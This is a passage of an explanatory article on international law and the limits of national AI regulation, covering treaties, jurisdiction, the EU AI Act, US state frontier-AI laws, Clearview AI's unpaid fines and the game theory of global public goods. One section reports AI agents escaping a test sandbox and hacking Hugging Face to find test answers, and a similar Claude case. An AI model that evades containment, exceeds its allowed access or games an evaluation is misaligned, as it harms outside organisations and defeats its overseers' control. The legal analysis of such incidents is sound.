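# International law and the limits of national AI regulation

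## What do national and international law each do?

National law consists of the rules a state makes for the people, companies and public bodies under its authority. International law consists of the rules states accept in their dealings with one another. Both already apply to artificial intelligence (AI), which a company can build in one country and sell in nearly all the others. Lawyers and governments disagree about how many of the resulting dangers each state can handle through its own laws and which dangers, if any, need international rules.

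The dispute is mostly about advanced AI, also called frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A system that counts as advanced this year may be ordinary two years later. A general-purpose system can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts without a separate version for each. A developer trains such a system by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips until the resulting software, the model, performs well. Few companies can pay for this, and most of those that can are in the United States and China. Use is far more widespread. A finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy to a data centre abroad, and customers almost anywhere can reach it over the internet.

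Suppose a company trains a model in country A and hosts it on servers in country B for customers in country C. One of those customers uses the model to help shut down the computers of a hospital in C.

### Who makes the rules, and whom they bind

In each of the three countries, a legislature passes statutes, ministries and agencies write detailed regulations under them, and courts interpret both. These rules bind people and companies whether or not they agree, and inspectors, police and judges enforce them with fines, closure orders and prison. A's legislature can order the company to test the model before release, B's regulators can inspect the data centre, and prosecutors in C can charge the person who attacked the hospital. However, C's police cannot simply enter the company's offices in A. A state can sometimes apply its law to conduct abroad (jurisdiction to prescribe), but it generally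 cannot compel obedience outside its borders (jurisdiction to enforce) unless another state consents.

Above A, B and C there is no common legislature. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, an article on AI and international law, describes national law as vertical, with subjects under a sovereign, and international law as horizontal, with states that are at least notionally equals. Rules among equals have to come from somewhere, and the standard list of places is Article 38 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945), the treaty that governs the United Nations' main court in The Hague. Under that article the judges apply:

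- treaties, which the Statute calls "international conventions";
- custom, meaning "a general practice accepted as law";
- general principles of law, which national legal systems have in common (good faith is the usual example);
- court decisions and the writings of leading scholars, but only as aids to working out what the rules are.

Article 38 formally applies only to the International Court of Justice, but in practice lawyers use it as a general test of what counts as international law. Crawford explains in *The sources of international law* that a proposed rule may qualify if one or more of the recognised sources support it.

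The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Conventions, protocols and charters can all be treaties. The parties must carry out a treaty in good faith, and they cannot use their own national law to excuse a failure to do so. If state A promises states B and C in a treaty that it will make developers test their models, and A's parliament then refuses to pass the statute, A is still in breach.

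A rule of customary international law exists when states generally behave in a certain way and do so because they believe the law requires it. Governments roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but this is not a customary rule because nobody thinks it is legally required. Once a customary rule exists, it binds even states that never signed a treaty. The International Court of Justice applied this to climate change in a July 2025 advisory opinion, which answered a legal question from the UN General Assembly. Such opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but they carry weight as the court's reading of the law. The judges held that customary duties to protect the climate are the same for every state, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. A state that stays outside the treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies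 meet those duties.

A treaty may write down an existing custom, and a treaty rule may become custom if enough states come to follow it as law.

### Why consent matters so much

According to Chesterman, international law generally prohibits a state from doing something only if that state has consented to the prohibition. The authority for this is the 1927 judgment in the *Lotus* case between France and Turkey. The principle is strict for treaties, which under the United Nations convention on treaties create no duties for an outside state unless it expressly accepts them in writing. If states A and C agree by treaty that every advanced model must pass a safety test, state B may go on hosting untested models.

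Consent also affects which parts of a treaty bind a state and when the state can leave. B may join with a reservation, a statement that a certain clause will not apply to it, unless the treaty forbids the reservation or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. B may leave on the terms the treaty provides. If the treaty has no exit clause, B may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and B must give at least twelve months' notice.

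International law rests mainly on consent, with important exceptions. Customary rules can bind states that never signed a treaty containing them. A few peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, override any treaty that conflicts with them. The UN Security Council can also impose binding measures on an unwilling state when it finds a threat to the peace.

### From states to companies

In the example, a company built and hosted the model, and a private person misused it. International law does not easily bind either of them. Individuals can commit international crimes, such as genocide, and Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* describes companies as having a social responsibility to respect human rights. But most international duties fall on states, which have to impose them on companies and individuals through national law.

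Suppose that countries A, B and C are parties to a treaty that requires each of them to make developers test advanced models. A developer in A has a duty to test because of A's statute, which A's regulator enforces. If A never passes a statute, it has broken its promise to B and C, but a developer that doesn't test its models may not have broken any rule. In some countries judges apply certain treaties directly, while in others a treaty has no effect in the courts until the legislature acts.

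Attribution is the legal test of whether an act counts as the act of a state. A private company's conduct normally fails that test, but the state can still be responsible for its own failure to regulate the company. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that states cannot be responsible when the emissions come from private actors. It said a state may be responsible if it did not take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by companies under its jurisdiction. The court treated this as part of due diligence, a duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent certain harms.

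### Signed, ratified, in force

A treaty usually becomes law some time after it is signed, although news reports often treat the signing as that moment. Negotiators first settle the text, which at an international conference takes a two-thirds vote unless the same majority chooses another rule. States then sign. For most large treaties, a signature expresses willingness to continue the process, and the state consents to be bound only later, by ratification. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the gap gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the legislation that the treaty requires. A state that did not sign in time can usually join by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

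A treaty may not yet bind a state that has ratified it. Many treaties enter into force only after a fixed number of states have consented, and some also require consent from certain kinds of state. An AI treaty might, for example, need consent from twenty states. A has signed it, B has signed and ratified it, C has done neither, and eighteen other states have ratified it. Only nineteen states have consented, so no state has to carry out the testing duty yet. If C now accedes, the treaty enters into force for B, C and the eighteen others, but not for A, which has only signed.

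A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification does not yet have to carry it out. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

A treaty can take years to enter into force. States concluded the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. Many routine two-party treaties bind on signature alone, without ratification. Anyone assessing a particular agreement, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, therefore has to check which states have signed it, which have ratified it and whether it is in force.

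### Soft law

Much of what governments announce together is not legally binding. Soft law is the usual name for declarations, principles and codes that states or firms endorse without taking on a legal obligation. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, governments often deliberately choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. But a declaration can also be binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, for example, is a treaty. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, which can be hard to establish.

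Soft law can gain legal force. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not meant to be binding, but some of its provisions reflected customary law or later became part of it. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice cited the Rio Declaration's principle on scientific uncertainty when determining how much care states must take.

National legislatures and funding bodies can also turn voluntary guidelines into binding rules. Chesterman recounts how biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and wrote safety guidelines for gene-splicing, which many countries soon made into laws or conditions for research funding. In 2017 a meeting at the same conference centre produced the Asilomar AI Principles, which Chesterman thinks have had far less authority. The biologists nearly all worked at public institutions, and one event could bring most of the leading ones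 together, whereas AI developers are scattered and compete with each other.

### Courts and sanctions, and what is missing

If C believes that A has broken an international duty over the hospital attack, it might consider suing A at the International Court of Justice. The *Statute of the International Court of Justice* allows only states to be parties to a case, so the hospital cannot sue there and nobody can sue the company. The court's judgments are final, but they bind only the states in the case, and only for that case. Most importantly, the court can hear the case only if both states consent. A and C can agree to submit their dispute, or a treaty between them may send disputes to the court. Otherwise, both must have filed a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction in advance.

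As of March 2026, seventy-five states had declarations accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), with Iceland filing the latest in February (Karsu, 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). The UN has 193 members, and neither the United States nor China has such a declaration. States also attach conditions to their declarations, which may therefore cover less than they seem to. Canada rewrote its own in August 2023 and now requires at least six months' written notice before another state brings a case. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, calls the combined result an effective withdrawal.

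Outside the courtroom, states have several ways to press one another:

- A state can impose sanctions of its own, such as trade restrictions.
- It can take countermeasures, acts that would normally be unlawful but are permissible as a response to another state's breach.
- If one party commits a material breach of a treaty, the others may be able to suspend it. Where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the rest, as it could in a disarmament treaty, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself.
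- The Security Council can order sanctions that every UN member must apply, though any of its five permanent members can veto them. China and the United States both hold a veto.

Unlike A's own legal system, international law has no police force, and no court that can summon a state without that state's agreement. Just Security describes its enforcement mechanisms as notoriously scarce. Chesterman considers enforcement the biggest hurdle, but regards the weakness as partly deliberate, because stricter rules and stronger institutions would attract fewer states.

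### Interests that belong to everyone

Most governments have an interest in safe roads, and each can pursue it with its own speed limits, because bad driving in one country does not make the roads in another more dangerous. A global interest, by contrast, is one that people in all or most countries share and that no state can secure alone. The clearest example is avoiding a worldwide catastrophe.

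Smallpox shows that the same problem can require both national and international action. From the late eighteenth century, a government with the vaccine could protect its own population, but it could not eradicate the disease while the virus survived in other countries. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated only in 1980, after more than a decade of joint action.

Calling something a global interest creates no legal duty. Lawyers have two concepts that come close, and one is common concern. The climate treaties call climate change a "common concern of humankind". Because the phrase applies to a problem rather than a place, it can cover what a state does inside its own territory. *Sovereignty Strikes Back* (Ahmad and Bogdanova, 2025) describes the principle as predominantly environmental. Some scholars want to extend it. A book that the World Trade Institute in Bern announced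 in 2021 (WTI, 2021) proposes it as a framework for any cooperation problem over cross-border public goods needed for peace, security and welfare. The firm legal authority is narrower than this proposal. The International Court of Justice held that states have a legal obligation to cooperate on climate change, but it based this on an existing customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. Even there, states need not conclude a treaty, but they must make good-faith efforts to arrive at some suitable form of collective action.

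The other concept concerns who may complain. A duty ordinarily runs between two states, so if A breaks a promise it made only to B, C cannot complain. But a state owes some duties *erga omnes*, "towards all", meaning to the international community as a whole. The court introduced the term in *Barcelona Traction* (1970) and gave the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples. A treaty version, *erga omnes partes*, covers duties that each party owes to all the other parties. In 2025 the court classed the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm to the climate and the rest of the environment as *erga omnes*, though it did not consider AI.

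There is still no settled way to recognise such a duty. Jackson and Paddeu (2026), in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*, find that the court has considered whether states have a common interest in compliance, how important the rights are, and whether anyone could enforce the duty if only injured states could complain.

A state can therefore act against a breach that has not harmed it. The Gambia was not a victim when it took Myanmar to the court in 2019 under the Genocide Convention, and the judges accepted that it was entitled to bring the claim. Such a state can demand that the breach stop and that the victims receive reparation, but it can claim none for itself. It still needs a basis for the court's jurisdiction. Treaties often contain a clause sending disputes to the court, which is probably why nearly all of these cases have relied on them. When Jackson and Paddeu wrote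 in April 2026, only one case, Nicaragua's against Germany, had rested even partly on customary duties owed to all states.

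## How far does a national AI law reach?

After an attack on its hospital, country C would probably turn to its own law first. C's jurisdiction to prescribe lets its parliament forbid anyone, anywhere, to supply customers in C with an untested model, including the company in A that trained the model involved in the attack. C's jurisdiction to enforce is much narrower. Its officials can seize money that the company keeps in C, but they need A's consent to seize money in A. A third kind, jurisdiction to adjudicate, is the authority of a state's courts to hear a case against a particular defendant. C's courts might accept the hospital's lawsuit because the damage happened in C.

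States can help each other overcome these limits. A may extradite a suspect to C or search the company's offices at C's request, usually under a treaty. A's courts may also enforce a judgment that orders the company to compensate the hospital. They are much less likely to collect a fine for C's regulator, because courts commonly refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. Most US states base their foreign money judgment laws on model statutes that exclude fines and penalties.

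### The *Lotus* and the effects doctrine

The *Lotus* judgment of 1927, usually cited for the idea that states may do what no rule forbids, decided a dispute about jurisdiction. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, sinking it and killing eight people. When the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, the authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him of manslaughter. France argued that Turkey needed a rule allowing it to try a foreigner for something he did on a French ship outside Turkish waters, while Turkey argued that it could do so unless a rule forbade it. The two governments took the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for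 Turkey.

The court held that a state may not enforce its laws or otherwise exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. But it left states wide discretion to apply their laws and courts to events abroad. It also noted that the officer's negligence had taken effect on the Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory.

States later reversed the result for ship collisions. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the flag state or the accused person's own state may prosecute. Many lawyers also think the judgment gave states too much discretion, and expect a state to show a genuine connection with whatever it regulates. The least controversial connections are conduct on the state's territory and conduct by its nationals.

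A more disputed basis for jurisdiction is the effects doctrine, under which a state regulates foreign conduct that has effects at home. The leading case is a 1945 American judgment about aluminium producers, some of them foreign, who had agreed on quotas through a Swiss company. The court held that US competition law covered agreements made abroad if the parties meant to affect American imports and did so. Other governments resented this, and in 1980 Britain passed a law that let businesses recover part of the damages they had paid under such American judgments. Opinion in Europe has since shifted towards the doctrine. In *Intel* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

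A state whose residents use a foreign model should easily meet a test of this kind. But a general-purpose model has effects nearly everywhere, so dozens of states could regulate the same developer, and their rules may conflict. The doctrine is also harder to use to prevent harm. If a company in A is still training a model and has not yet offered it to anyone, C can cite only effects the model might have later.

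### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most developed attempt to regulate foreign AI companies. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, works through Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. The Act covers:

- providers (roughly, developers) that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters;
- deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems, if they are in the EU;
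- providers and deployers outside the EU, if people in the EU use the output of their AI system.

A provider places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there commercially, even free of charge. The European Commission's examples, listed by the law firm Freshfields, include a download, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website and an API (a connection through which customers' software can use the model). A developer in San Francisco can therefore come under the Act without opening an office in Europe. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide from the law firm Weil, recommends that American providers who want to avoid the Act write contracts that exclude use in the EU.

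The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it for the regulator to deal with.

The Act has two sets of exclusions that matter for advanced AI. One covers systems that a provider supplies exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The other covers research. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research,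 development or prototyping before market placement, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. The Act does not expressly mention models that a company uses only internally.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. However, the Act does not let European inspectors enter a data centre in California. The Commission's leverage comes from the European customers and assets that companies want to keep. Its evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU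 AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California can enforce its law against them without a foreign government's help. Its statute on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. As Pistillo points out, they must also assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. SB 53 is more explicit on this point than the EU Act.

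New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

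These laws select developers mainly by computing power and revenue, so they can apply to out-of-state companies. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The US Constitution limits how far one state may burden business in the others, but the limit is loose. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Congress is the greater threat to the state laws because it could override all three.

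US states have the same difficulty as the EU in enforcing their laws against a foreign developer. California's attorney general could allege that a Chinese company with users in Los Angeles had broken SB 53, but collecting the penalty would depend on whether the company had money or business in the United States.

### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a company in New York, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. European regulators had little doubt that their law applied. The EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, covers a company outside the EU if it monitors the behaviour of people inside, and Britain kept the same rule after leaving. Five authorities fined Clearview:

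| Authority | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if violations continued |

The four EU authorities fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, not counting the conditional Dutch penalty. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable and said it had no place of business or customers in the EU. It did not file an objection in time, and the Dutch regulator said the company could therefore no longer appeal. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, saying the company had ignored the EU authorities. None of the authorities had announced collecting any of the money by then. The complaint was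 partly an attempt to find a stronger means of enforcement, since managers who travel to Europe can face arrest there.

Clearview contested its fine in court only in Britain. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled for the company because its customers were foreign law-enforcement bodies, whose activities the regulation did not cover. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, holding that the British regulator had jurisdiction over Clearview, and sent the case back for a decision on the company's remaining arguments. More than three years after imposing the fine, the regulator had won on jurisdiction to prescribe but still had no final order for payment.

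American plaintiffs did better against Clearview. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of privacy claims, many under an Illinois law on biometric data, that gave the people affected a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. The court had authority over Clearview and its assets. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed to European fines than Clearview because both have paying customers and subsidiaries in the EU. A developer that served no Europeans, or that left the EU market, could respond as Clearview did.

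### What twenty other governments have written

Most governments are in C's position, with no developer of advanced AI on their territory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what twenty of them had adopted or proposed by 30 July 2026. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya.

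Five researchers worked from original legal texts and did not accept news reports or summaries. They included a law, guideline, strategy or bill if it defined general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such AI. They then extracted every provision in four areas, and recorded that a jurisdiction had nothing in an area only after a full search. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The search produced 101 documents:

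- On evaluation and verification, the researchers found 136 provisions, of which six are in binding law.
- On prohibitions and monitoring, they found 183, of which 127 prohibit something.
- On the reporting of serious incidents, they found 27, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.
- On the assessment of large-scale risks, sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision, but 46 percent of the provisions place the duty on a public authority and not on a company.

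A provision can count in several areas, so adding the figures would count some provisions more than once. Across all four areas, only 22 percent of provisions are binding.

Few of the binding provisions apply to the company that builds the model. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide rules requiring providers to assess risk. Their paper is inconsistent about binding duties to evaluate models. In the abstract, they say that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty on developers, but in the detailed findings they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as applying to developers. Outside the EU, they found no binding rule now in force that requires providers to report serious AI incidents.

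Several governments are instead building the capacity to test models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models extensively, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it has no statutory powers. Eleven of the jurisdictions have some kind of evaluation body, but according to Schwab and colleagues, only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

The study probably makes the EU look somewhat more complete than it is, because its categories come partly from the EU Act. It also leaves out defence and national security, where governments often do not publish their rules. It records what the documents require, which may differ from what companies do. For example, a Japanese expert said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Even so, these governments could not enforce a large majority of their provisions against a foreign developer, even one with an office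 in their capital.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them in a "sandbox", an isolated environment without open access to the internet. The models worked as agents, meaning that they carried out long series of actions on their own. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, give these dates:

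- On 8 July agents exploited a flaw in an internal software service and reached the public internet.
- Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.
- On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems. It connected this with Hugging Face the next day and informed the company.
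- On 21 July OpenAI told the public.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also attacked one other outside service and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of changes to its public models, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. An earlier warning had come in May, when agents reached the internet. Another came on 27 June, when a security alert led staff to the test, but the staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

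Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Anthropic disclosed a similar case, in which its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The break-in seems to have been mainly an American event. OpenAI is in San Francisco, and Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) states that the attack took place in the United States. This made jurisdiction unusually simple, since American authorities could make the rules, hear the cases and enforce the outcome without any other country's help.

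### Which national laws applied?

Of the three American state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. It required OpenAI to publish a safety framework and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but not to get approval for the test or meet a fixed standard for isolating it. The EU Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. They did not require approval either, and the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until twenty days after the intrusion ended.

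OpenAI may not have had to report the incident under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena found that the California, New York and Illinois laws all define "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury, death or very large damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

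The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they deceived anyone. One could read the events as agents using every available means to finish a task. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the damage was small. They conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report. Even a mandatory report would have needed little more than the date and a short summary. They object that reporting is meant to show how dangerous an incident was, yet under these laws a company is expected to know that before it reports.

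Criminal law also fits poorly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would probably prohibit the same conduct by a human, according to Mishcon de Reya, but no individual directed this attack. Britain's basic hacking offence requires a person who intends to gain unauthorised access. Neither country has clearly made it a crime to carelessly let a dangerous system loose.

The case for a duty to report is stronger in Europe. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", a duty that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes in full. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm to property, but considers many of its terms vague. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*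 that the incident was reportable, though similar ones in future may not be. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. The Office may have had a stronger legal claim to information about a mainly American event than any authority in the United States had under the state AI laws.

### The research exemption and the Commission's inquiry

It is less certain whether the Commission can punish anyone, because both companies were testing models when the break-ins happened. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported the views of lawyers who say the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The law firms' guides partly support this. Weil advises that a general-purpose model which a company uses only internally is generally outside the Act, unless it is essential for providing a product or service or affects individuals' rights.

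In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) disagrees and argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Pistillo, who wrote before the incident, takes a position in between. On this reading, the Act covers AI that a company uses internally, unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research, but arguably doesn't cover testing before internal use begins. It would therefore cover a research model that employees also use for everyday programming, but probably not one that has never left the test environment.

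The Commission has a stronger argument for models that the company also sells in Europe. Once the Act covers a model, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life, including development before release. This duty could help the Commission with GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had put it on the EU market or was preparing to, but it would help less with the unreleased model that caused most of the damage. The exemption in Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

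So far, the AI Office has only requested information from providers. It sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Meanwhile, the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

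Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption, and that the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, which could begin that month or be delayed until January.

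## When does a global risk call for international law?

National law often struggles with harm that starts abroad, but states do not always need a treaty to deal with it. If factories in country A put toxic paint on toys, country C can ban the toys from its shops and stop them at its ports, whatever A does. A treaty is more useful when C cannot protect itself this way and A has too little reason of its own to act. Economists and lawyers have studied such cases for decades, mostly in disease control, pollution and fishing.

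### Why each state does too little

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. A factory that dumps waste in a river, for example, saves money at the expense of towns downstream. If the whole river lies in one country, the government answers to both the factory and the towns and can weigh their interests, but towns across a border have no vote in the decision. Esty (2008) treats it as well established that officials give little weight to costs and benefits beyond their own area of responsibility. For the same reason, economists generally want a regulator's authority to cover everyone a problem affects.

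Suppose four states face the same danger. Each can take a precaution that costs it 10 and prevents harm worth 8 in each of the four states, including its own. One precaution therefore brings a total benefit of 32. But a government that counts only harm at home sees a benefit of 8 for a cost of 10, so it does nothing. The table shows how one state fares, depending on how many of the others act.

| Other states that act | Result if this state acts | Result if it abstains |
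|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 22 | 24 |

In every row, a state does better by 2 if it abstains. All four states therefore abstain and gain nothing, although each would gain 22 if they all acted. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Barrett (1999) calls decentralisation fatal to the common good when states play such a game only once. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they have some chance to reward and punish each other.

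The safety that the precautions produce is a global public good, meaning that it benefits all countries because nobody can exclude those that did not contribute. A state that enjoys this safety but leaves the precautions to others is free-riding. Bodansky (2012) describes global public goods as "externalities writ large" in *What's in a Concept?*.

If each precaution averted harm of 12 at home, every state would gain a net 2 by acting alone, so states would not need a treaty even though the danger would still cross borders.

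With the original numbers, a rule works if the penalty for breaking it is more than 2. A penalty of 3, for example, would cut the free rider's result from 24 to 21, which is less than the 22 it gets by complying. This penalty seems small compared with a gain of 22, but some state has to impose it.

### Threats that states would carry out

The simplest punishment is for the other states to stop taking precautions too. Between two states this can work well. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of the United States and Canada, which could each promise to clean up the Great Lakes only as long as the other does. In the numerical example, two cooperating states gain 6 each. If one cheats, the other would lose 2 by continuing to cooperate, so it stops, and the cheat ends up with nothing.

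The threat is much weaker when all four states cooperate. If one drops out, the other three still get 14 each if they keep cooperating, and nothing if they all stop. The fourth state knows that they would hurt themselves by stopping. The threat is weak in a group of three for the same reason, because the two remaining members would still get 6 each by continuing.

An agreement is usually considered stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, a test that *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains. Here, only an agreement between two states is stable. If a third state joined, its gain would fall from 16 to 14. So two states would take the precaution and two would free-ride, and the four together would gain 44 instead of the 88 possible if all of them took it.

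A larger agreement therefore needs penalties that hurt the free rider more than the states imposing them. It also needs a way to put pressure on states that never join, since they break no promise by staying out. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* says states need incentives to join with deep commitments, stay in, and comply. Trade could be one source of pressure. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that linking trade to a public good can at best make it in each state's interest to cooperate if enough others do. Governments would still have to trust each other to start cooperating.

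Some states may also need to be paid to take precautions. Suppose each precaution averts harm of 8 in each of three states but only 2 in the fourth. Acting costs the fourth state 10 and saves it 2, so it would want more than 8 in compensation. Its precaution averts harm of 24 across the other three, so they could pay this and still benefit. Barrett argues that inequality of this kind can make a public good easier to supply.

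### Where one state is enough

The incentives to supply many global public goods are more favorable than in the four-state example. Barrett sorts these goods by whose effort counts in the 2006 chapter and *Why Cooperate?* (2007). A "single best effort" good needs only one state, or a small group, to supply it.

Developing the polio vaccines did not require a treaty, because the benefit to Americans alone was greater than the cost. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed them in the United States with money from a private American charity, the March of Dimes, and the rest of the world got the vaccines too.

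If no single state would gain enough from a project to fund it alone, law can help several states share the cost. European governments did this in the 1953 treaty that created CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Sharing the cost is harder when the people who would benefit are poor. According to figures Barrett cites, diseases of the world's poorest people made up 90 percent of the disease burden in 2000 but attracted 10 percent of research funds.

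Law may also have to decide what a capable state is allowed to do. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, gives asteroid defence as an example of a "single best effort", meaning one that a single state could make on behalf of all. Green writes in *Planetary Defense* that a nuclear explosion may be the best or only way to divert an asteroid in extreme cases, but efforts to disarm and to keep weapons out of space weigh against using one. Other countries would have good reason to want a say before anyone launched the bomb.

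### Where every state has to succeed

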